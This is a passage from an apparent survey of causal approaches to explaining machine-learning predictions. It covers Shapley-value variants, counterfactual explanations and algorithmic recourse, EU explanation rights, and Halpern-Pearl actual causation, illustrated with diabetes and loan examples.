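Heskes and colleagues show a further weakness of asymmetric Shapley values using the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent and evenly distributed and the output is 1, each input gets ¼. Adding an arrow from X₁ to X₂ with a strength of zero changes neither the data nor the function, but the asymmetric values change to 0 and ½. Causal Shapley values stay at ¼ each. Heskes and colleagues still consider the asymmetric orders reasonable for events with a clear sequence in time, because some psychological work suggests that people mainly blame the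 first event in a chain.

### Credit for arrows

In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) argue that any division of credit among features hides part of the system. In their example, adapted from Pearl, a model predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The features are the season, the rain, a sprinkler and the wetness of the pavement, but the model uses only the sprinkler and the wetness directly. Marginal Shapley values give the season no credit, though changing the season would change the prediction. Asymmetric Shapley values give the season all the credit, though turning off the sprinkler would also change the prediction. Causal Shapley values divide the credit, so a feature gets less merely because its effects are also in the graph.

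Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows in the causal graph, each of which carries the value of a cause to its effect. At first, every arrow carries a value from a background case, such as a typical patient. The calculation then updates the arrows one at a time to the values of the case being explained, and an arrow's credit is its average effect on the output over the allowed orders. For any line across the graph that separates the root causes from the output, the credits of the arrows crossing it add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x is the case being explained and x′ is the background case. The credits along a line next to the output show what the model uses directly, while those along a line next to the root causes show where the difference began.

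Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that under this scheme only root causes contribute anything of their own. A glucose reading, for example, also depends on noise that breakfast does not explain. Their method, DAG-SHAP, updates the arrows into a feature before the arrows out of it, and each updated arrow carries the feature's actual value, including noise. A feature's credit is the sum of the credit for its outgoing arrows.

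Sun and colleagues illustrate the difference between causal Shapley values and DAG-SHAP with two features, X₁ = u₁ and X₂ = X₁ + u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The output is the larger of X₁ and X₂. Since X₂ is never smaller, the output is u₁ + u₂, which averages 1. When X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, both noise terms are at their maximum, each half a unit above its average. Relative to the average output, causal Shapley values give 0.25 to X₁ and 0.75 to X₂, because setting X₂ to 2 also includes the part that came from X₁. DAG-SHAP gives 0.5 to each, which matches the noise. (Sun and colleagues print different figures, partly because they subtract 0 instead of the average output of 1.) They also present DAG-SHAP as the only method in their comparison that has all four of a set of desirable properties. This is weaker evidence, because they chose the properties and designed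 the method to satisfy one of them, the treatment of noise.

Averaging over orders becomes slow with thousands of features, as in gene expression data. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) avoid this by adapting Integrated Gradients. They fit a model that predicts each feature from its causes and use it to pass changes along the graph. A feature's direct credit comes from the slope of f with respect to that feature. Its indirect credit comes from multiplying the slope of f with respect to an effect of the feature by the slope of that effect with respect to the feature. With the average patient as the baseline, the 100 g breakfast gets −6.4 directly and 0.4 × 0.4 × 40 = +6.4 through glucose, for a total of zero. The glucose reading gets the remaining 10.

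On simulated data, Michiels and colleagues compared each method's ranking of the features with the true effects of intervening on them. Their method matched the accuracy of causal Shapley values and cut the running time from hours to minutes. The causal methods all used the true mechanisms in this comparison. For real cells that had received interferon-β, only an approximate graph was available. On these data, their method ranked the transcription factors (proteins that regulate genes) behind the response higher than two methods that use no graph did. It is still unclear how much errors in the graph affect the rankings.

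### Attributing the outcome itself

All of these methods explain the output of f. Do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, explain the real outcome Y:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses "causal Shapley value" as another name for the do-Shapley value, while Sun and colleagues distinguish the two by their targets. The distinction matters in the breakfast example. No intervention on breakfast or glucose changes whether a person has diabetes, so v(S) is 0.15 for every S and both features get do-Shapley values of zero. These values are correct for the disease but don't help explain the score. Do-Shapley values suit outcomes that the features help to cause, such as university admission when the features are family income and hours of tutoring.

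With d features there are 2^d sets S, but many amount to the same intervention. If tutoring affects admission only through test scores, then setting both tutoring and scores has the same effect as setting scores alone. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), by Álvaro Parafita and colleagues, used this fact to avoid repeating calculations. Witter and colleagues go further and organise the whole sum around it.

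They put all sets with the same effect for this reason into one group. The smallest set in a group contains only features with a path to Y that avoids the other members. The largest set adds every feature whose paths to Y all pass through the smallest set. Everything between the two has the same v, so the Shapley value becomes

φᵢ = Σ wᵢ(c) v(c),

where c runs over the groups. The weight wᵢ(c) depends only on the sizes of the smallest and largest sets and on whether they contain feature i. To find the groups, the algorithm starts with the set of all features. Removing any member of a group's smallest set from its largest set gives the largest set of another group, and repeating this step reaches every group.

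The running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. In a chain of ten features, where each affects only the next and the last affects the outcome, only the fixed feature nearest the outcome matters, so the 1,024 sets fall into eleven groups, counting the empty set. If all ten features affect the outcome directly, every set is its own group and the method saves no time. Witter and colleagues learned graphs from 156 public datasets and found that the number of groups was often far below 2^d. Their estimators made smaller errors than general-purpose ones even with too few evaluations to cover every group, and the error vanished once every group was evaluated. They assumed the learned graphs were correct, so these results test the calculation, not whether the attributions were causally right.

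An exact sum is of little use unless its terms are identifiable, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions fix them uniquely. A hidden confounder can prevent this. Previously, an analyst had to check each group of features in turn and might discover a failure after hours of computation. Witter and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the d effects of setting one feature at a time. If the graph and the observational data determine all of these, they also determine the effect of every combination. If any single-feature effect is not identifiable, the do-Shapley values are not identifiable either.

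For 20 features, this means 20 checks instead of up to about a million. The theorem takes the graph as given but assumes nothing about the form of the equations. If a check fails, the analyst needs either an assumption about that form or an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only through the feature in question.

### Features that only remove noise

Breakfast is useless for predicting diabetes by itself, but it makes the glucose reading more informative. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common attribution methods do with one. Their outcome z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the features are

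x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂,

where the noise terms η₁ and η₂ have correlation c. The second feature contains no information about z, but the best classifier uses it to cancel part of the noise in the first. If the noise variances are equal, it gives x₁ and x₂ weights in the ratio 1 to −c.

Most of the methods therefore make x₂ look important. Permutation importance, for example, measures how much shuffling a feature's values among the cases worsens the predictions. With both variances at 0.8 and c = 0.5, the formulas that Wilming and colleagues derive give an increase in squared error of 2.11 for x₁ and 0.32 for x₂. The linear activation pattern gives x₂ exactly zero because it uses the covariance between a feature and the classifier's output, and the classifier has removed the part of its output that varied with x₂. Wilming and colleagues report that most methods also highlighted the suppressors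 in the earlier simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021).

Whether this is an error depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues tentatively require an important feature to have a statistical association with the outcome, and x₂ has none, even though f changes with it. The case against the usual methods is stronger when people use attributions to learn about the world. Stefan Haufe and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) that a model may use an attribute only to remove its influence from other features. An auditor who sees a high importance for sex could then mistake this correction for discrimination.

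On the causal graph, the suppressor and the outcome meet at a collider, and conditional Shapley values condition on that collider whenever the set S contains it. One remedy is to compare each feature with the outcome separately, but some features are informative only together. If Y is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone gives any information about Y, but the two together determine it.

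Martin and Haufe keep the other features as context but set them instead of observing them. They define

I(X_j, S) = E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

and average this over the sets S with the usual Shapley weights. They call the result the cc-Shapley value, for "causal context". Unlike a do-Shapley value, it treats the feature under study as an observation. A high glucose reading can therefore count as evidence of diabetes even though it does not cause the disease. For breakfast, the context is an intervention on glucose, which erases the arrow from breakfast to glucose and with it the only link to diabetes. Breakfast gets zero. Martin and Haufe prove that the same is true of any feature that the graph separates from the outcome.

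They tested the idea on 3,000 random linear SCMs, each with eight features and an outcome, by measuring how a second feature changed the coefficient of the first. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider between the first and the outcome, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from the value it had without any context, while setting it left the coefficient unchanged.

In their BMI example, the patient has fasted and the features are BMI, glucose and average blood sugar. The equations make the risk of diabetes rise from 12 per cent at a BMI of 25 to 27 per cent at 35. Ordinary Shapley values nevertheless gave a high BMI negative relevance, because glucose and average blood sugar are effects of both BMI and diabetes. The cc-Shapley values for a high BMI were positive.

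Martin and Haufe's real data are concentrations of eight proteins in cells, with the protein PKA as the outcome. Considered alone, another protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, but its cc-Shapley values kept the positive association. Nobody knows the correct importance of these proteins, so the experiment shows that the correction can change a conclusion on real data, but not that the new conclusion is right.

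The method also needs a known graph without hidden confounders and two fitted models for every feature and context. The credit it assigns still measures association, so a feature that merely shares a cause with the outcome will usually get some.

### One patient under seven methods

Suppose a patient ate 120 g at breakfast and has a reading of 140. After such a breakfast, people without diabetes average 85 + 48 = 133 and people with it average 173. The reading is therefore strong evidence against diabetes, and f gives a risk of 0.001, compared with an average of 0.15. Sarpong and Commey recommend that any paper with Shapley values name the value function, and the table shows how much the Shapley values depend on it. The figures are on the probability scale and use the unrounded constant, 109.3, in f.

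| Method | Credit to C | Credit to G | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.42 | +0.27 | What do the numbers entered into the program do to the score? |
| Conditional | −0.31 | +0.16 | How does learning each value change the score we expect? |
| Causal | −0.36 | +0.21 | How does setting the real breakfast and the real glucose change the score? |
| Asymmetric | 0 | −0.15 | What does the breakfast tell us about the score, and what does the reading then add? |
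| DAG-SHAP | −0.10 | −0.05 | How much of the score comes through each arrow? |
| Do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | How does setting each feature change the risk of diabetes itself? |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | +0.16 | Is each value a sign of diabetes when we set the other feature? |

The first three rows differ only in what they assume about the missing feature. Fixing only the breakfast at 120 g gives an average score of 0.04 if the reading keeps its population distribution, and 0.15 if the reading responds to the meal. Fixing only the reading at 140 gives 0.73 if people go on eating as usual, and 0.61 if we infer from the reading what they probably ate. The marginal method uses 0.04 and 0.73, the conditional method 0.15 and 0.61, and the causal method 0.15 and 0.73.

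Martin and Haufe regard the negative causal value for breakfast as false. It would be false as a statement about diabetes, but it is defensible as a statement about the score, because half of the average comes from the order in which glucose is already at 140, and a larger breakfast then lowers the score. This is easier to see in DAG-SHAP, which assigns values to the arrows. The arrow from breakfast to glucose gets +0.31 and the arrow from breakfast to the output gets −0.42, which add up to the −0.10 in the table, allowing for rounding. The glucose reading's own arrow gets −0.05.

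The asymmetric and cc-Shapley rows differ even in the sign of the credit they give the reading. By itself, a reading of 140 raises the probability of diabetes from 0.15 to 0.61. After a 120 g breakfast, the same reading lowers it from 0.15 to 0.001. The asymmetric value uses only the comparison after breakfast, while the cc-Shapley value averages the two, (0.46 − 0.15)/2 ≈ 0.16. The cc-Shapley values do not have to add up to the patient's actual risk, and here the reading's value has the opposite sign from the change in that risk. A doctor would do better with the two separate comparisons than with their average, which makes a reading that nearly rules out diabetes look like evidence for it.

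## Counterfactual explanations and advice on changing a decision

An attribution divides up a prediction f has made, but someone who gets an unwelcome prediction may care more about what would change it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving such people a short statement, such as that the bank refused the loan at an income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. They hoped these statements would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The proposal runs into trouble with the last aim, which requires the most causal knowledge.

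### The nearest input with a different prediction

To find a statement of this kind for an input x, a program searches for another input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired prediction and d is a distance between inputs. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far from x. In practice the program solves for x′, raises λ and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Different starting points can lead to different solutions, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that several may be more helpful than one.

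The result depends heavily on the distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k,

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature k from its own median. Dividing by it makes features in different units comparable, and summing absolute values tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the statement short. They tried several distances on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. With plain squared distances, the search returned a value of −0.3 for race, which the data code as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned an earlier grade average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7. The recommended distance gave more sensible results. One Black student would have had an average predicted score with 33.5 on the exam instead of 28, and if white. This shows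 that the network depends on race. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a statement that leaves race unchanged would not show that race is irrelevant.

For the patient who ate 60 g and had a reading of 140, f gives a risk of 0.935 with the unrounded constant, 109.3. The median absolute deviation is about 17 g for breakfast and 12 points for glucose. If each change is divided by the deviation for that input, the nearest input with a risk of one half has a reading of about 133 and the same breakfast. If only the breakfast entry may change, it has to rise to about 77 g to bring the risk to one half.

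Both statements are true of f and useful for finding mistakes in the data. If the patient actually ate 80 g, the second statement shows that correcting the entry would bring the risk below one half. Wachter and colleagues give this use as one reason for leaving out causal relations, since it is sensible to treat errors in different entries as independent. They also argue that an accurate causal model is hard to build and harder to explain to the public.

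As advice, "eat 77 g" is useless, because a larger meal would also raise the reading and leave the risk at 0.935.

### From inputs to actions

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, replace the search for an input with a search for an action. Recourse, in this literature, means actions a person could take in the world to get a different decision. Their method looks for the cheapest set of interventions A that changes the decision:

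min over A: cost(A; x), subject to f(x_A) ≠ f(x) and x_A = F_A(F⁻¹(x)).

F stands for the equations that turn noise into features, and f gives the decision. F⁻¹ recovers this person's noise from their features (abduction). F_A then applies the equations, as altered by the action, to that noise, so x_A gives the features the person would have after acting. Further constraints can rule out impossible actions, such as getting younger, and implausible results.

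In the main example from Karimi and colleagues, a bank grants a loan when salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. Under the nearest-input method, the advice is to raise the balance to $30,000. But suppose people save 30 per cent of their salary, so that balance = 0.3 × salary + U, where U is $2,500 for this applicant. A $10,000 raise then also adds $3,000 to the balance, which brings the total to 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000. Karimi and colleagues measured effort as the change in each feature divided by its range, and by this measure the raise took about half as much effort as increasing savings directly.

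They prove that changing only the features that differ in the nearest input is, in general, guaranteed to work only if those features affect no others. Otherwise, the person would have to keep those other features from changing, which may be difficult or impossible. The side effects can also cancel the benefit. For example, moving a rice paddy uphill to improve its yield also exposes it to colder air, so the predicted yield may not change.

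On German credit data, the nearest-input advice for a 32-year-old man was to wait six years before applying again. The causal advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which required 42 per cent less effort by the same measure. Across 50 rejected people, nearest-input advice required on average 39 per cent more effort than causal advice when f was a logistic regression and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree. These differences were calculated within an SCM with an assumed graph and linear equations, and no applicant tried the advice. They also depend on the effort measure, which treats waiting several years as comparable with asking for a smaller loan.

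A person may be unable to make the change that would reverse a decision. They can change their credit score through income or savings, for example, but not directly. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, let each person also rule out features they personally cannot change. In their experiments, this substantially reduced how often the recommendations worked and how realistic the resulting features were. Ignoring such limits could therefore make a recourse system look more useful than it is.

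### When the equations are uncertain

Calculating x_A requires the true equations, and even a perfect experiment may not reveal them. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a simple example. A feature X, either 0 or 1, affects a score W, and the decision is favourable when W is at least 1. In one SCM, W = X + U. In the other, W = U when X = 0 and W = 1 − U when X = 1. Since U is normal with mean 0, U and −U have the same distribution, so both SCMs give the same distributions for all observational and experimental data.

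If a person has X = 0 and W = 0.5, then U = 0.5. Setting X to 1 raises this person's score to 1.5 in the first SCM, so the action is certain to work, but leaves it at 0.5 in the second, so it is certain to fail. Under either SCM, an experiment on the whole population would give a success rate of one half, which is correct as an average but wrong for this person.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, used a similar pair of SCMs to prove that, in general, nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations if the features a person acts on affect other features. This holds for any amount or type of data. They therefore propose two methods that aim for a high probability of success, both of which assume the causal graph is known.

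One method assumes that each feature is a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. Instead of fitting a single function, it uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, and computes the person's counterfactual features under many functions that fit the data. If f gives the probability of a favourable decision, an acceptable action has to satisfy

E[f(X_A)] ≥ 0.5 + γ √Var[f(X_A)],

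where X_A is now random because the equations are uncertain. A larger γ makes the advice more cautious. With γ = 0, the average only has to reach 0.5. In tests on synthetic and semi-synthetic loan data, methods that relied on one fitted SCM often recommended actions that failed or that cost more than necessary. The assumption of added noise does a lot of work here. It excludes the second SCM in the example above, and no data could justify excluding it.

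The other method assumes nothing about the form of the equations. It estimates an interventional quantity, the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant, so it cannot determine what would happen to that applicant.

An average over similar people can also mislead because of how those people are chosen. Plečko and colleagues give an example with four features, each 0 or 1, in which a favourable decision requires at least three 1s. V₁ and V₂ are fair coins. V₃ is 1 only if V₁ and another fair coin, U₃, are both 1. V₄ is 1 if V₂ or a further coin is 1. If a person for whom all four features are 0 sets V₁ and V₄ to 1, the decision becomes favourable only if V₃ also becomes 1.

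For this person, the chance is one half. V₃ had to be 0 while V₁ was 0, so its old value contains no information about the coin U₃. Suppose an analyst imagines everybody taking the action and then selects those who match the person's remaining features, V₂ = 0 and V₃ = 0. None of them succeeds, since they have only two features equal to 1. The analyst has treated the old value of V₃ as a value measured after the action. Matching on V₂ alone, which the action does not affect, would give the right answer of one half here. But matching only on unaffected features discards information about the individual, and that was the information that mattered in the earlier example with W.

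### A second attempt is a new event

A counterfactual holds the person's noise fixed, but someone who follows advice applies again later, when part of the noise may have changed. Plečko and colleagues use an exam as an example. The score is

T = X + 2U₁ − U₂ + U₃,

where X is 1 for students who went to office hours, U₁ is ability, U₂ is stress and U₃ is sleep. The three noise terms are independent and standard normal, and a pass requires a score of at least 1. A student who skipped office hours scored 0. With all the noise fixed, attending would have raised the score to exactly 1, a pass. In a resit two weeks later, ability is the same but stress and sleep are new. Given the first score, the second has a mean of 1 and the chance of passing is only one half.

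The same thing happens with the blood test. Suppose the patient with a risk of 0.935 repeats the test without changing anything, so that the noise U in the reading is drawn again but the diabetes status stays the same. The new risk will be below one half about 12 per cent of the time. If a clinic credited its advice with every improvement, it would therefore include some that were due to chance.

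Plečko and colleagues model how much of the noise persists by comparing a person's rank before and after acting, among people with the same values of the causes. A parameter τ equals 1 if everyone keeps their rank and 0 if the old rank gives no information about the new one. Observational data cannot determine τ because they include each person only once. An analyst therefore has to try several values, or an institution can estimate τ by recording what happens to people who act on advice and return. That estimate has to account for the fact that only rejected people get advice. The simplest version of the method also assumes that the new noise follows the same distribution as the old, which would fail if, for example, people did better on a second exam from practice alone.

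### When the graph is uncertain

So far we have assumed that the causal graph is known, but several graphs can often fit the same observational data, and they may imply different effects for the same action. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the data do not show whether a mortgage applicant's savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other. Setting both savings and debt is slightly harder but works under both graphs, because it no longer matters which variable affects the other.

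Their stricter method looks for the cheapest action that meets the probabilistic condition on every candidate graph. Such an action may not exist, so a looser method gives each graph G a weight π_G, with the weights summing to 1, and requires only that

Σ π_G × 1{the action passes on G} ≥ 1 − ε,

where the indicator 1{…} is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and ε is the share of the weight on which the action may fail.

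They tested both methods on simulated chains of 20 variables, for which 20 graphs are compatible with the data. The stricter method found an action for 341 of 1,000 people, and 251 of those actions worked in the SCM that generated the data. The looser method required an action to work only in graphs carrying 80 per cent of the weight, so the action could fail in four graphs, including the true one. It found actions for 436 people, but only 184 worked. All 436 actions passed a fresh check against the fitted models, so passing such a check is poor evidence that an action will work.

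The looser method did better on a semi-synthetic loan problem in which applicants could not directly change their savings. With eight candidate graphs, the stricter method produced advice for 19 of 1,000 people. The looser one produced advice for 202, and its advice succeeded for more people in total. Neither method accounts for hidden confounders or for the possibility that the true graph is not among the candidates.

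### Changing the decision or changing the outcome

A patient could take a glucose-lowering drug just before the test. With the same 60 g breakfast, a drop of 7 points brings the risk below one half, but the patient would still have diabetes. The nearest-input method and the method of minimal interventions could both recommend taking the drug, since both are designed to change the output of f.

Improvement-focused recourse aims at the real outcome. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, write it as

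min over a: cost(x, a), subject to P(L_after = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t,

where L_after is 1 if the person really has the good outcome after acting, such as being qualified for a job, and t is the required probability. In the breakfast SCM, this method would recommend nothing, because no intervention on breakfast or glucose affects diabetes. That is less satisfying for the patient but more honest.

The distinction also matters to people who want only a favourable decision, because organisations retrain their models. Suppose a company's model favours programmers who either have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. The degree teaches skills, whereas GitHub activity is a result of having them, and software can fake it. If many applicants are advised to increase their activity and fake it, activity will stop indicating skill. The retrained model will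 then give it no weight and reject the applicants who relied on it.

König and colleagues prove that, without hidden confounders, advice can undermine itself like this in only two ways. Either the advice tells people to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity, or such an effect influences the decision or the advice. In the second case, even advice to acquire real skills can undermine itself. In their example, half of the applicants have a degree, and each applicant has an unobserved trait U, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if U is above 0.45, and those without one if U is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without one are active only if they are qualified.

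The model accepts everyone with a degree, since 55 per cent of them are qualified, and rejects people with neither a degree nor activity. All the rejected people have U of at most 0.55. If they get degrees, only the 18 per cent with U between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified. Once people who followed the advice make up a fifth of the training data, only about 43 per cent of degree holders are qualified, and a model retrained on that data rejects them all. König and colleagues show that advice to act only on causes stays valid if the unobserved influences are new at each attempt, or if they are unchanged and the equations have a suitable form, such as linear with added noise.

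To measure the effect, König and colleagues fitted a linear SCM to college data used to predict first-year grades. They let rejected applicants follow the advice, then retrained the model on data that included them. The acceptance rate of these applicants fell by nearly 80 per cent under nearest-input advice and under causal advice that aimed only at changing the decision. It did not change under improvement-focused advice. The drop was so large partly because they made effects easier to change than causes, but this might well be true for a rejected applicant looking for the easiest route.

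Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, turn from the advice to the model and try to choose one that anticipates how people will respond. In their framework, a person picks the action a that maximises

w·(x + Δx(a)) − cost(a)/κ,

where w contains the weights of a linear model, Δx(a) is the change in all features after the action spreads through the graph, and a larger κ makes actions cheaper. The organisation retrains on the responses and repeats this until w stops changing. On credit data from Taiwan, the process settled within a few rounds. On a semi-synthetic loan dataset, it failed to settle when actions were cheap, though a version with small gradual updates behaved better. The stable models had lower prediction error after people responded than a model trained without regard to responses, and the advantage grew with κ. All of this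 assumes a linear predictor and a known graph.

### Counterfactuals that break no causal law

An intervention replaces an equation, which breaks a causal law at one point. Backtracking counterfactuals keep every equation and change the background conditions instead. People often reason this way. For example, they might say that if a train had arrived on time, it must have left on time, rather than imagine it jumping forward along the track. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022), by Julius von Kügelgen, Abdirisak Mohamed and Sander Beckers, develops this reading for SCMs.

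Their definition adds a distribution P(U* | U), which expresses how readily one would consider alternative noise values U* given the actual values U. It usually favours values close to the actual ones. The calculation conditions on both the facts and the supposed change, finds the most plausible U*, and runs the original equations with them.

Suppose the patient with diabetes, who ate a 60 g breakfast and had a glucose reading of 140, had instead had a reading of 116. Under an intervention on glucose, the breakfast stays at 60 g and f gives a risk of about 0.001. Under backtracking, the 24-point drop must come from earlier causes. If we keep diabetes fixed and minimize the change in the noise, measured in squared standard deviations, half the drop comes from breakfast and half from the other influences on the reading. Breakfast would have been 30 g, which removes 12 points, and the other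 influences would have been 12 points lower. The risk would then be about 0.11, higher than under the intervention because a reading of 116 is less reassuring after a smaller breakfast.

This interpretation has the advantage of describing a patient the equations could produce without outside interference. When the features have no effect on one another, each feature is its own noise, and finding the closest U* means finding the nearest input. Backtracking can therefore be seen as a nearest-input search that respects the causal relations among the features. Its weakness is that no data determine which P(U* | U) to use. In this example, giving more probability to the patient not having diabetes could change the answer completely. The result is also not advice, because the patient cannot choose the other influences on the reading. Backtracking is useful for learning what would have led to a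 different result, but interventions are better suited to deciding what to do.

### What EU law asks for

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since found one in Article 15(1)(h), when it decided Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy enough.

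The court held that a person subject to such an automated decision can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or algorithm is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests involved.

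For credit profiling, the judgment adds that a national court could accept information on how far a variation in the personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed. Such information concerns the decision already made, so a company could provide it by stating the nearest input that would have changed the result, without any causal model of the customer's life. The judgment does not require the company to advise the customer on what to do next, so the statement could comply even if it would fail as advice.

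Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation, from the organisation that uses an AI system, of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it also applies to decisions that are not fully automated. The article does not mention counterfactuals or causes.

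Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in Chapter III. That would not by itself change the date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III also contains the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so delaying that rule could lead to disputes about which decisions Article 86 covers in the meantime.

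## Finding the actual causes of a single output

Knowing which changes to the data would have altered a decision does not always reveal the reasons for it. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if the applicant has a low income or has missed a payment, and both are true of one applicant. If L stands for low income, M for a missed payment and R for refusal, each 1 if true and 0 if not, then R = max(L, M). Changing only L or only M to 0 would leave R at 1, because the other condition is enough for the bank to refuse.

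Lawyers use the "but-for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The refusal is overdetermined, meaning that either condition alone was enough to produce it, so neither passes the test. Yet telling the applicant that neither contributed to the refusal would be absurd. Theories of actual causation, which concern the causes of one particular event, try to repair the test so that it counts such conditions as causes without also counting irrelevant facts.

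### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential repair in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. In this modified form, a set of variables X with the actual values x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold in the SCM, with the noise at its actual values:

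1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and a possibly empty set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ while W stayed at its actual values.
3. No smaller set contained in X meets the first two conditions.

When W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. The first condition holds for this loan because L, M and R are all 1. Low income alone fails the second condition, because R stays at 1 when L changes to 0, whether or not we hold M fixed at 1. The missed payment alone fails for the same reason. Changing both L and M to 0 makes R = 0, so the pair {L, M} meets the second condition. It also meets the third, because neither member meets the second condition alone. The pair is therefore the actual cause, and Halpern calls each member part of a cause.

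Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, however, low income is a cause by itself, and so is the missed payment. These versions allow W to take values it did not actually have, so we may suppose that there was no missed payment, and then the income decides the outcome. They also require the outcome to persist under such suppositions while X keeps its actual value, and the loan example meets this condition. Treating each problem as a cause is closer to how people talk, but the modified version distinguishes this bank from one that refuses only applicants with both problems. At that bank, each problem would be a cause by itself under all three versions.

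Considering hypothetical values of other variables can also make an irrelevant variable count as a cause. In one of Halpern's examples, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and lights up when at least two positions match. One switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1. The earlier versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition count the switch at 1 as a cause of the light, because its position would have mattered if one of the others had also been at 1, but the modified version does not.

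The set W matters when one reason prevents another from operating. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else without a check. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused a loan. By the but-for test, neither her gender nor her credit caused the refusal, since a man with bad credit would have failed the check and a woman with good credit would not have had one. But Alice did not fail a check. If we hold that fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is an actual cause. Her credit is not, because the bank rejects women whatever W contains.

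In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed grading causes by their degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the candidate. For the overdetermined loan, M must change before L matters, so k = 1 and each condition has responsibility ½. If four grounds were each sufficient for refusal, each would have responsibility ¼, and a single ground would have 1. Unlike Shapley values, degrees of responsibility need not add up to a fixed total.

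*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) uses a version suited to the modified definition. This version divides 1 by the smallest combined size of X and W for any cause containing the variable. The loan again gives 1/(2 + 0) = ½. For Alice's gender, the new formula gives ½ rather than the old formula's 1, because it counts the variable held fixed even though that variable keeps its actual value.

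### Explanations a person can act on

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) starts from what someone could do with an explanation. It adapts a loan example from Karimi and colleagues, in which income plus five times savings must exceed $225,000 for approval and people save 30 per cent of their income. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and an initial deposit of $25,000 has savings of $40,000 and a total of $250,000, which is enough. But an applicant who hears that this income and deposit suffice might conclude that savings don't matter, spend $20,000 of them and lose the loan. Savings of $45,001 would be enough at any income.

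Beckers's sufficient explanation therefore consists of the values that suffice and a set N of variables that nobody may intervene on. Given those values, the variables in N must stay the same however the variables outside N are set. For the income and deposit to suffice, N must include savings. Leaving savings alone is different from holding them at their current level, which would be an intervention.

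A counterfactual explanation adds alternative values that would have led to a different outcome, and lists any variables that must stay at their actual values. For the rejected applicant in the earlier example, a raise of about $10,000 would have been enough, but only if the deposit stayed the same and savings rose with income as usual. Without the extra savings, the applicant would have needed a raise of about $25,000. Stating these conditions makes the explanation safe to use as advice.

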